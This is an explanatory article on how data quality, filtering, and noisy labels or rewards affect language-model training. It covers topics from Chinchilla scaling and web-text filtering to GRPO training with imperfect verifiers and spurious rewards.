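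Since compute is about 6 × N × D, a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more data. Chinchilla, the model the law is named after, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 0.083 + 0.163 + 1.69 = 1.936. A model four times as large, trained on a quarter of the tokens, uses the same compute but has a predicted loss of 0.052 + 0.241 + 1.69 = 1.983. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute budget. The usual rule of thumb is now 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers train some small models on far more because they are cheap to run.

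### A term for data quality

The Chinchilla law treats all tokens as equally useful. Subramanyam and colleagues added a quality term Q, the share of training samples that are undamaged:

loss = A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ) + E

To estimate the exponents, the researchers deliberately damaged some of the training text. For language modelling, they trained a small network on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of web text, and damaged a sample by replacing half its tokens with random ones. For English–German translation, they used 0.5, 1 or 2 million sentence pairs, and damaged a pair by blanking out half its tokens. They tested seven shares of damaged samples, from 0 to 50%, and ran each combination of dataset size and share three times, for 63 runs per task.

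When Q falls, the loss stays constant only if D^β × Q^γ stays the same, so the dataset has to grow by a factor of (1/Q)^(γ/β). The table uses the estimates from Huber's method, which limits the influence of outliers.

| Task | β | γ | γ/β | Data needed if half the samples are damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | 0.396 | 0.401 | 1.01 | 2.0 times |
| Translation | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.69 | 1.6 times |

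For example, training a model with 100 million parameters on 5 billion clean tokens takes 6 × 10⁸ × 5 × 10⁹ = 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. If half the samples are damaged, the model needs about 10 billion tokens and 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to reach the same loss, so half the compute is wasted. Under this law, changing the model size doesn't avoid the waste, because damage raises the required D by the same factor for every N.

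The multiple of 2.0 means the damaged samples contribute almost nothing. Half of those 10 billion tokens are in undamaged samples, and the model learns about as much from the whole set as it would from that half alone. In translation, a damaged pair still contributes about a quarter as much as a clean one. Subramanyam and colleagues suggest that one language can partly make up for gaps in the other.

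Better data also changes how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget. If each token is more useful, the model needs fewer of them, and more of the compute can go into making the model larger. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original law, cites a finding that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality data.

### Is the damage milder than theory predicts?

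Subramanyam and colleagues conclude from the low values of γ that the effective amount of data falls more slowly than theory predicts, but the number to compare with theory is γ/β. The theoretical exponent, γ₀, describes the effective sample size, D × Q^γ₀. It is about 1 for measurements with bell-curve errors and about 2 for randomly flipped labels. Their own derivation raises this sample size to the power β, so the exponent on Q in the loss, which is γ in the fitted law, equals β × γ₀.

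By that measure, language modelling (1.01) matches the theory for bell-curve errors almost exactly, and only in translation (0.69) does noise do less harm than that theory predicts. In both, noise does less harm than under the theory of random flips, which gives an effective sample size of D × (1 − 2η)². At η = 0.1, (1 − 2η)² is 0.64, which is much closer to Q⁴ (0.66) than to Q² (0.81), so an exponent of 2 understates the harm that theory predicts. But that formula is for two classes, which makes it a poor standard for text. A randomly swapped token can be any of about 128,000, so the errors rarely reinforce one another, and half the tokens in a damaged sample are still correct.

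The fitted law also underestimates the harm in the largest language-modelling runs. At 10 billion tokens, damaging half the samples raised the measured loss by 0.087, while the law predicts 0.050. Based on a curve of the same form fitted to the three clean results, those 10 billion tokens were worth about 3.5 billion clean ones, a ratio of 2.9. The ratio was 2.0 at both smaller sizes, and for translation it ranged from 1.5 to 1.8 with no clear trend. Three dataset sizes are too few to establish that damage becomes more harmful with scale, but nothing in these runs suggests that more data makes it harmless.

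The estimate of γ for language modelling hardly changed between two practical learning rates (the size of the training steps), but it fell by more than half at a rate so high that training became unstable. A bigger limitation is that each task used only one model size, so the experiments can't confirm the claim that better data allows a smaller model to reach the same loss. Random tokens also don't closely resemble the spam, menus and repeated text on real web pages, and a developer would have to estimate Q indirectly for those pages.

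### Filtering real web text

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used a large language model to grade 460,000 web pages for educational value. They trained a small classifier to predict these grades and used it to filter 15 trillion tokens down to the 1.3 trillion that make up FineWeb-Edu. To compare FineWeb-Edu with other datasets, they trained 1.71-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training data.

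The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, after 38 billion tokens. The model trained on the next-best dataset for this test needed 300 billion tokens, or 7.9 times the training compute, to reach a similar score. The saving is specific to this kind of test. On broad web text and social media, a model trained on the data before educational filtering generally had a lower loss than the FineWeb-Edu model.

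*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for comparing ways of selecting training data. Participants choose text from a large collection of web pages, then train a model whose size, training recipe and number of tokens are fixed. Li and colleagues' best filter was a simple word-based classifier trained to distinguish instructions with answers and popular Reddit explanations from random web pages. They kept the 10% of documents it scored highest. In a test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, this raised the score from 27.5 to 30.2, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. Three of the six other filters gave scores slightly below 27.5.

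A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens of their filtered text scored 44.1, while a model of the same size trained on 276 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9. The better dataset therefore saved at least half the training compute, about 3,600 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip.

Li and colleagues also report matching Meta's Llama 3 8B on average with 6.6 times less compute. That saving can't be credited to the data alone, because the models' training recipes also differed. Results also depend on the choice of test. In another comparison, their model used a seventh of the compute of Meta's older Llama 2 7B and scored 5 points higher on MMLU, but averaged 2.3 points lower across all 53 tasks.

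Neither team counted the compute used to select data in these comparisons. Penedo and colleagues needed 6,000 H100 hours to run their classifier. The MMLU comparison saved 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or about 2,700 hours at the speed that Li and colleagues report for a model of similar size. Classifying the whole collection therefore took more than twice the compute that one run saved. A developer who wanted only 38 billion tokens could have classified a small part of the collection in about 175 hours. But Penedo and colleagues also used an estimated 80,000 H100 hours to train over 70 models while developing and testing their datasets. The savings from small runs can't offset that compute unless many developers use the published data.

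### Choosing examples during training

A filter of this kind grades each document once. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, instead choose examples at every training step. Their method, RHO-LOSS, works as follows:

1. Train a small model on held-out data and record its loss on every training example.
2. At each step, draw ten times as many examples as the batch needs and compute the main model's loss on each.
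3. Subtract the small model's loss from the main model's.
4. Train on the tenth of the examples with the largest differences.

If the main model has already learned an example, its loss on that example is low, so the difference is small. The difference is also small for a randomly mislabelled example, which has a high loss under both models because nothing in the held-out data predicts the wrong label. Like early stopping, this safeguard fails when the held-out data contain the same systematic errors.

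The researchers also measured how much random label noise slows training. On CIFAR-100, ordinary training took 65 epochs to reach 40% accuracy with the original labels and 79 after they randomised 10% of them, an increase of 22%. RHO-LOSS took 48 epochs with the original labels and 49 with the noisy ones. An older approach, which trains on the examples with the highest loss, reached a final accuracy of only 4% on the noisy version because it mostly selected mislabelled examples.

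Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024), in *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning*, use the same difference to select images with captions. Their method, JEST, relies on a reference model trained on a smaller, carefully filtered collection. It scores examples jointly because, in this type of training, an image's usefulness depends on the other images and captions in the batch. They compared the resulting model with SigLIP, which is the same size and was trained on 40 billion examples. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method of choosing text to further train a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and compares it with training without selection.

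In all three trials, the model trained on selected data matched or beat the baseline. The savings were much smaller once the researchers included the compute used to select the data.

| Trial | Saving in training alone | Saving with selection counted |
|---|---|---|
| Mindermann and colleagues, noisy web images of clothing | 18 times fewer steps | 2.7 times fewer FLOPs |
| Evans and colleagues, JEST at full image resolution | 10 times fewer examples | 4.3 times fewer FLOPs |
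| *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection* | 10 times fewer tokens | 3.9 times fewer GPU-hours |

Much of the difference comes from scoring examples that the model never trains on. RHO-LOSS scores ten examples for each one it trains on, and scoring an example takes about a third as much compute as training on it. Each step therefore takes about 4.3 times the usual compute, and the method saves compute only if it reduces the number of steps by more than that factor. On most of the smaller benchmarks, the reduction was less than threefold.

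Evans and colleagues reduced the compute needed for scoring by using low-resolution images. This version used about 11% as much compute as SigLIP, but it also did half its training at low resolution, which saves compute whatever the data. They calculated the totals for both versions by multiplying the number of examples by the compute per step, which leaves out training the reference model. Training that model on 2 billion examples, one of the amounts they tried, would add about 5% of SigLIP's compute, raising the low-resolution version's total from 11% to 16%.

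RHO-LOSS did not save compute on ordinary text. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) pretrained BERT, an older language model, with RHO-LOSS and with the standard method, giving each the same running time on a reference machine. After 24 hours, RHO-LOSS scored 77.8 on one set of language tasks and the standard method scored 78.3. The 24 hours included the time spent scoring examples during training, but not the time spent on the small model. In a further 12-hour test that left out all the time spent on selection, RHO-LOSS had a slightly lower loss on held-out text but still did no better on the tasks. A likely reason is that web images often have wrong labels, whereas the label in pretraining is the next token in the text.

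Kaddour and colleagues also describe a common way to overstate a speed-up, which is to compare a finished model with a baseline that is only partway through a longer run. Models usually perform best at the end of a run, when the learning rate is very low, so the baseline looks worse than it would have if its schedule had ended at the point of comparison.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) train a data filter to reduce compute. A small model, the rater, gives each document a weight, and a language model takes a few training steps on the weighted documents. The researchers then calculate which changes to the rater's parameters would have lowered the language model's loss on held-out text, and make those changes. They tested the rater by training pairs of identical 1-billion-parameter models, one on filtered data and the other on unfiltered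 data.

Training on the filtered data saved up to 46.6% of the compute needed to match the baseline, after counting the compute used to apply the filter. That figure excludes training the rater, which took another 58.4% of the compute of one baseline run. At that saving, a developer would use more compute with the rater than without it to train one model, but less in total to train two. The savings were large on lightly filtered collections and small on C4, which its creators had already filtered strictly. On some measures, the model trained on filtered C4 never matched the baseline.

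In a test by its developers, the later FLUX pipeline saved training compute even over data that was already well filtered. *FLUX* (2026) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters needed 1.23 × 10²¹ FLOPs to reach an average score of 50.5% when trained on the text that Li and colleagues had filtered. It needed 8.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 34.4% less, when trained on text from the FLUX pipeline.

*Reversible Foundations* (2026), an account of training a model with 120 billion parameters, reports that a data-selection method called OPUS gave an eightfold saving in training tokens on a much smaller model. This figure leaves out the compute used for selection, so it isn't directly comparable with savings that include it. The account warns that the scorer used for selection would have discarded essential but unusual material, such as the formats a model uses to call other software, so the model's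 developers protected such data from the scorer.

*When Data Selection Pays for Itself* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews trials that did count the compute used to select data. In one, a method called MATES repeatedly reselected the training data for a 1-billion-parameter model. The model performed as well as one trained on random data while using 43.3% of the compute, including selection. In another, removing near-duplicates and diversifying the documents took 888 GPU-hours of analysis and saved about 4,300 GPU-hours of training.

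These net savings, like those in the table above, are mostly twofold to fourfold, and all come from models far smaller than the most advanced ones. With larger budgets, filtering may save less. But selection takes up a smaller share of the compute if a small model can choose data for a large one. In fine-tuning experiments by Yin and Rush, methods that need little compute, such as matching words, did best at small and medium budgets. Yin and Rush estimate that scoring text by a model's loss is worth the compute only if the model being trained is about 5 times as large as the one doing the scoring. For a gradient-based method that uses more compute, the ratio is about 10. Both ratios are extrapolations from smaller models. The gradient method also became competitive once the compute it used was shared across about 10 tasks with the same model and collection of text.

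## Whether filtering still helps when compute is plentiful

When compute is limited, filtering avoids wasting it on poor documents. A developer with far more compute could train a large model on everything several times over, and might be running short of good text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) point out in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that the dataset Li and colleagues filtered from the web contains about 3.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion. Researchers disagree about whether the discarded text would improve such a model or harm it.

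### Five filters against the unfiltered web

Mohri and colleagues randomly sampled 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token collection of web pages (Common Crawl) and made five filtered versions of the sample.

| Version | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two very common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Documents without much repeated text | 45.3% |
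| English | Documents that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass these and similar filters | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb without duplicates and low-graded documents | 2.1% |

They trained models of several sizes on each version, from a fraction of a pass to many passes, and looked for the lowest loss at any amount of compute. They measured the loss on three curated collections of English text, which should favour filtered training data.

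The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse on the unfiltered sample than on every filtered version except the strictest, and showed no sign of catching up even after 100 billion tokens of training. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample gave the lowest loss with enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss overall, 3.37, came from a model with a billion parameters trained on the unfiltered sample. Scores on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

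These runs used very little text. The strictest version contains only about 14 million tokens, so comparing it with an unfiltered sample almost 50 times as large is not very informative. Mohri and colleagues therefore tried 100 million tokens filtered in the same way, and the unfiltered sample still did better. However, they used the same batch size for every run, and 14 million tokens fill only 27 batches. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeated data call for smaller batches, and that regrouping the documents into new sequences on each pass makes more passes worthwhile. A recipe tuned for small datasets might have narrowed the gap. The English filter alone removes 72% of the tokens, so much of the text missing from the stricter versions is probably ordinary writing in other languages.

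### Junk that a large model can set aside

To test the effect of text that was certainly poor, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the sample. The first was random strings built from 10,000 made-up words of three to eight letters. The second was additional web documents with their words shuffled.

Both kinds harmed the smallest model, and the harm shrank as models grew. At 330 million parameters, models trained on the sample plus shuffled documents overtook those trained on the sample alone after about 11 billion tokens. The only exception was the mixture with eight times as much shuffled text as real text, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Shuffled text carries some information, since scrambling "The capital of France is Paris" leaves "France" and "Paris" in the same document. Adding 20% random strings slightly improved the result, even though they carry no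 information. Mohri and colleagues suggest that the strings discouraged memorisation or happened to resemble real text in their word lengths and spacing.

They also offer a simple mathematical model of why size matters. Suppose the data contain five separate patterns. Learning the three useful ones would lower the average error by 5, 2 and 1, and learning the two junk ones would lower it by 4 and 3. A model with room for only three patterns minimises its error by learning those worth 5, 4 and 3, so it misses two useful ones. If it were trained on filtered data, it would learn all three useful patterns. A model with room for five learns every pattern, so filtering doesn't help it.

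The argument assumes that data is unlimited and that the model can recognise junk from its input. The second assumption fails at the first word of a document, because the model has no earlier text from which to tell whether the document is shuffled. The model trained with shuffled text lost its advantage on first words, and Mohri and colleagues don't expect larger models to regain it.

### Text that is false

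A model of any size will learn the wrong capital of France if its training data often includes the sentence "The capital of France is Copenhagen." Unlike random strings, which teach the model nothing about France, this false sentence has the same form as a true one.

Mohri and colleagues estimated how common such text is by searching the web collection for documents related to exam questions in four subjects. They then had a language model judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. Most did neither. In medical genetics, the worst of the four, an average of 2.80 documents supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. The search covered only subjects with rare, easily matched keywords, so it is weak evidence about topics where falsehoods are popular.

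They also worked out when a filter would help. Assume that a well-trained model gives each answer a probability equal to its share among the relevant training documents. Let P be the share with the right answer, a the fraction of those documents that the filter keeps, and b the fraction of wrong ones that it keeps. After filtering,

probability of the right answer = P × a / (P × a + (1 − P) × b)

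The probability after filtering is higher than P only if the filter keeps a smaller share of the wrong documents (b) than of the right ones (a). In the medical genetics example, P is 2.80/3.03, or 92%. A filter that keeps 10% of the right documents and 5% of the wrong ones raises the probability to 96%, and one that keeps 5% of the right documents and 10% of the wrong ones lowers it to 86%. A filter that grades style or educational tone may not separate true from false, and a very strict one can remove nearly every correct document on a rare subject.

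Earlier theory by Cheng, Asi and Duchi covers labels from several annotators. Mohri and colleagues summarise it as showing that a model does better without cleaning if it can represent how the errors arise, while cleaning makes learning more robust if the model is imperfect. For example, a majority vote produces the same label whether radiologists split 3–2 or agree unanimously, which discards information that a good enough model could have used.

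### Filtering in a single pass

The best filter also seems to become looser with scale when no text repeats. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues introduced BETR, a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. They kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of a web collection called Nemotron-CC and trained each model for one pass or less. Keeping 3% worked best below 10²¹ FLOPs and 10% at around 10²². Their fitted curve is

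best share to keep, in per cent = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × compute^0.25

so ten thousand times the compute calls for ten times the share. They put the best share at 30% for 10²³ FLOPs, but the runs behind the fit stopped at 6 × 10²¹. When they held the model's size fixed and only trained it for longer, the best share rose much more slowly. This agrees with the finding of Mohri and colleagues that small models cannot make good use of poor text however long they train.

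Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, looked for the same trend with another kind of filter and found none distinguishable from noise. They suspect that the BETR result depends on extrapolation. Their largest listed run trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens, using about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. At that scale, strict filtering also worked better in the BETR experiments, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to.

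Nait Saada and colleagues mainly studied why filters work. Developers generally assume that a classifier like the one Li and colleagues used, which compares a trusted collection with ordinary web text, finds documents resembling the trusted ones. An ideal classifier of this kind gives a document the score

score = p(trusted) / (p(trusted) + p(web))

where each p is how common such documents are in that collection. Suppose one type of document makes up 10% of both collections, and another makes up 1% of the trusted collection and 0.1% of the web. Their scores are 0.50 and 0.91. The filter therefore favours the second type, although it is ten times rarer in the trusted collection, because it is even rarer on the web.

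The researchers found that stricter filtering generally raised benchmark scores but often made the model worse at predicting the trusted text itself. They then filtered the web for a "trusted" collection big enough to train on without repeats. A model trained directly on this collection reached 50.1% accuracy, while one trained on the top 1% of web text, chosen with the collection as the reference, reached 53.8%. They conclude that filters help mostly by removing bad text at scale, and advise against looking for a tiny "golden" subset.

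Another of their experiments shows that the benefit of filtering depends on training being limited. With some kinds of damage, a model trained on cleaner text predicted the damaged text better than a model trained on the damaged text itself. This couldn't happen with perfect training, because enough damaged text would prepare a model to predict it at least as well as any other data. The cleaner text was easier to learn from in the time available, and its advantage shrank as the number of training tokens grew.

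### When the good text runs out

Strict filtering leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes how the value of repeated text usually falls towards zero after a few passes, and how further training eventually raises the loss on new text.

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed that longer training can reverse the ranking of two datasets. They trained image-and-caption models either on 128 million pairs from the web or on the 10% of those pairs that a popular filter kept. After 128 million training examples, the model trained on filtered data scored 7.5 percentage points higher, averaged over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million, the model trained on unfiltered data scored higher. By then, the first model had trained on each of its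 pairs about 35 times, and the second fewer than four times. Goyal and colleagues warn that the reversal might come later with a bigger collection, because this type of training compares pairs with one another, and ten times as many pairs allow a hundred times as many comparisons.

A developer who runs short of good text can loosen the filter instead of dropping it. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) mixed highly graded web text with ordinary web text. The top 1% amounted to only 26 million tokens, and widening the selection worked better than repeating those tokens. The top 5% did best up to about 5 billion tokens of training, and the top 10% did best after that. At 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%. Mixing also allowed more repetition. Earlier work had found that repeating a whole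 dataset loses value after about four passes, but Sedova and colleagues could reuse a scarce source 15 to 20 times because the fresh text mixed with it limited memorisation.

### Choosing a mixture

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, turn this trade-off into a formula. They sort web text into six quality bands and estimate how much information a model gains from each:

information from a band = f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λR / log K))

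M is the number of different tokens used from the band, R the average number of passes over them, and K the total number of training tokens. The value per token, f, falls by about 60% from each band to the next. The last factor levels off as R grows, so each repeat adds less than the one before. λ is higher for larger models, which learn what they can from a text in fewer passes. The total information is the sum over the bands, and the predicted loss is 3.74 × information^(−0.044).

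Liu and colleagues used the formula to search for the best mixtures from a source of 500 billion tokens. The last column below is calculated from their shares.

| Model and training tokens | Top 5% | Next 15% | Next 20% | Remaining 60% | Passes over the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion parameters, 300 billion | 75.8% | 22.9% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 9 |
| 1.2 billion parameters, 1,000 billion | 49.6% | 49.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 20 |
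| 7 billion parameters, 300 billion | 54.8% | 44.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 7 billion parameters, 1,000 billion | 39.5% | 38.7% | 21.4% | 0.4% | 16 |

Larger models and longer training both need more varied data, as in the other experiments, but every recipe still leaves out most of the lower 60%. The formula cannot show whether poor text is harmful, because it gives every band a positive value by design.

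Its predictions for new mixtures and larger models were off by 0.15% of the loss on average and 0.96% at most. These errors are more significant than they look because doubling the information lowers the loss by only 3%, so a 1% error in the loss corresponds to an error of about 25% in the information. On 25 new mixtures for one model size, the correlation between predicted and measured loss was 0.76, which is high enough to discard bad mixtures but not to pick reliably between similar ones.

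### Saving the best text for last

A developer can also use poor text early in training and good text later. *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends a theory of training called functional scaling laws to data whose quality changes over time. In the paper's simplified setting, the remaining error consists of what the model has not yet learned, which shrinks with every update, and noise left by earlier updates. Each update adds noise in proportion to the label noise in its data divided by the batch size, and this noise fades as training continues.

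The best schedule depends on whether noise or learning is the bottleneck. If it is noise, cleaner data allow smaller batches. With a quarter of the label noise variance, a batch a quarter as large adds the same noise, so the same tokens provide four times as many updates. The timing of the good data then doesn't matter. If the bottleneck is learning, batches should already be as small as the hardware allows for most of the run, and the good data should come last so that less noise remains at the end. Conventional schedules reduce this benefit because they make the training steps smaller just as the best data arrive.

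Zhu and colleagues therefore cut the batch size when the curated text begins, hold it low for a while, and then raise it. They tested this on a model with 15 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active for each token, in a later training stage of 108 billion tokens. The model's average score was 51.5, compared with 49.8 under the better of two standard schedules. In a separate comparison on uncurated pretraining text, cutting the batch size did slightly worse than steadily raising it, as the theory predicts. The method took 10–20% longer to run because small batches use the hardware less efficiently. These tests don't show that poor text is worth including in the early stage, because they compared schedules, not filters, and the public-data version began with text that Penedo and colleagues had already filtered.

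### Scarce compute or scarce text

Most of the disagreement comes from whether compute or text is scarce. If compute is scarce, every poor document takes the place of a better one, as in the BETR experiments and in the trials where filtering saved compute. If text is scarce, poor documents add to the good ones, which a large model can still train on many times. Zhang's and Rolnick's experiments with wrong labels differed in the same way, since Zhang's replaced correct labels and Rolnick's kept them and added wrong ones.

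A filter that saves compute can therefore still keep a developer from building the best attainable model. When Mohri and colleagues enlarged their web sample to 10 billion tokens, a one-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered text needed about ten passes, or 100 billion tokens and about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, to beat the best result with RefinedWeb filtering. A developer with much less compute than that should filter. A developer training an 80-million-parameter model should filter however much compute is available, because at that sample size the unfiltered text never caught up.

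The compute needed also grows faster than the collection. The billion-parameter model needed only one pass over 670 million tokens, so a sample 15 times as large took 150 times the compute. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated from such crossing points to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways, one assuming four passes over the text and the other assuming 600 training tokens per parameter. By both estimates, unfiltered text starts to beat RefinedWeb near 10³⁰ FLOPs.

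Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, or one two-thousandth of 10³⁰. It also estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs would reach 10³⁰ FLOPs around 2030, though Mohri and colleagues cite a forecast of only 10²⁹ by then.

Such a run would be very different from current ones. By the rule of 6 × N × D, four passes at 10³⁰ FLOPs imply a model with roughly 170 trillion parameters. At 600 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on some 40 passes through the whole collection. Extending the BETR curve to 100% gives a far lower figure, about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which the largest runs have already passed. But "unfiltered" there means all of Nemotron-CC, which had already been deduplicated and cleared of much of its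 junk. The fit also assumes an unlimited supply of such text.

The forecast of 10³⁰ extrapolates from results on 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times as large. The full collection contains many duplicate pages, but a random sample of one token in 360,000 rarely contains two copies of the same page. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which repeating even a small part of the training data worsened the loss on new text. Mohri and colleagues don't expect duplicates to change their conclusion, but they did not test this. Their collection also ends before 2023, and they leave open whether the AI-generated text in later web pages would be harmful.

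## Wrong answers and noisy rewards in fine-tuning language models

A large model can learn to ignore junk text because it looks different from good writing. The model has no such cue for wrong answers in an answer key, which look just like right ones. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) depends on these keys because the model learns only from whether the verifier accepts its answers.

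### How one wrong reference answer misdirects training

For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The most widely used training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

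Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" four times. The table shows the advantage of each answer when graded against the correct reference answer and against two wrong ones.

| Model's answer | Reference 408 (right) | Reference 398 (wrong) | Reference 512 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | +1 | −0.58 | 0 |
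| 408 | +1 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 398 | −1 | +1.73 | 0 |
| 418 | −1 | −0.58 | 0 |

If the reference is 398, training makes the one answer with the same mistake more likely and both correct answers less likely. If it is 512, which the model never gives, all four rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the problem and the compute used to generate the answers is wasted.

A verifier can also misjudge an answer when the reference is right, for example when a program that compares text rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6%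 of wrong ones.

### The case that noise mostly slows learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two kinds of error in one number:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

J is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that accepts answers at random has J = 0. If a verifier accepts 75% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones, J is 0.5. A correct answer then receives 0.5 more reward than a wrong one on average, compared with 1 more under a perfect verifier.

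Let p be the probability that the model gets a problem wrong. With many answers per group and small training steps, Rad and colleagues derive

change in p per step = −(step size) × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is above 0, p falls towards zero. If J is 0, p has no tendency to move, and if J is below 0, p rises until the model is always wrong. They conclude that noise with a positive J affects only the speed of learning. Their formula for the slowdown is 1/J, so training with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps. (The paper prints 1/J as the ratio of speeds, but its other equations and its example show that it is the ratio of steps.)

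That factor is too low for a model that is already good, because σ also depends on the noise. When a model is nearly always right, most of the variation in its rewards comes from the verifier's mistakes. With false positives and false negatives both at 25%, the equation gives 2.4 times as many steps to bring p from 50% to 10%, and 4.9 times as many to bring it to 1%.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the verifier's verdicts at random. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

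| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning well, but the runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy as clean training. The theory predicts that it won't if the developer penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, which is a common precaution.

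Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also used short Python problems, each with three tests. With probability p, the noise rate, they reversed all the test results for a group of answers at once. Reversing all the rewards turns each advantage A into −A, so the average advantage is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A. At a noise rate of 20%, the average correction to the model keeps its direction and 60% of its size.

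For a model with 8 billion parameters, the average validation score was 0.890 with clean rewards. It stayed within 1 percentage point of that at noise rates up to 20% and was 2.0 points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, as the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing the results of single answers did more harm than reversing whole groups, probably because single flips scramble the ranking within a group. At a rate of 10%, the final score was 0.863 with single flips and 0.883 with group flips.

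Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. One of Alibaba's Qwen models still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4, so J alone doesn't determine how much noise a model can tolerate.

### Why random rewards seemed to work

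In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a language model can improve at mathematics even when its rewards are wrong or random. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding only answers that matched an incorrect label raised it by 24.1, and rewarding answers by coin toss raised it by 21.4. Llama and OLMo models gained little from the incorrect and random rewards or got worse.

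A coin toss has J = 0, so the improvement can't have come from information in the rewards. Shao and colleagues point to the model's existing tendency to reason by writing Python code without running it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. During training with spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. They attribute this rise to clipping, which limits how far each GRPO update can change the probability of an output and can favour behaviour that is already common.

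In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama. On a newer benchmark it completed none. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards gave steady gains on these, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly destroyed the model's ability. Much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 also disappeared when they tested the original model without the standard chat format, which had lowered its starting score.

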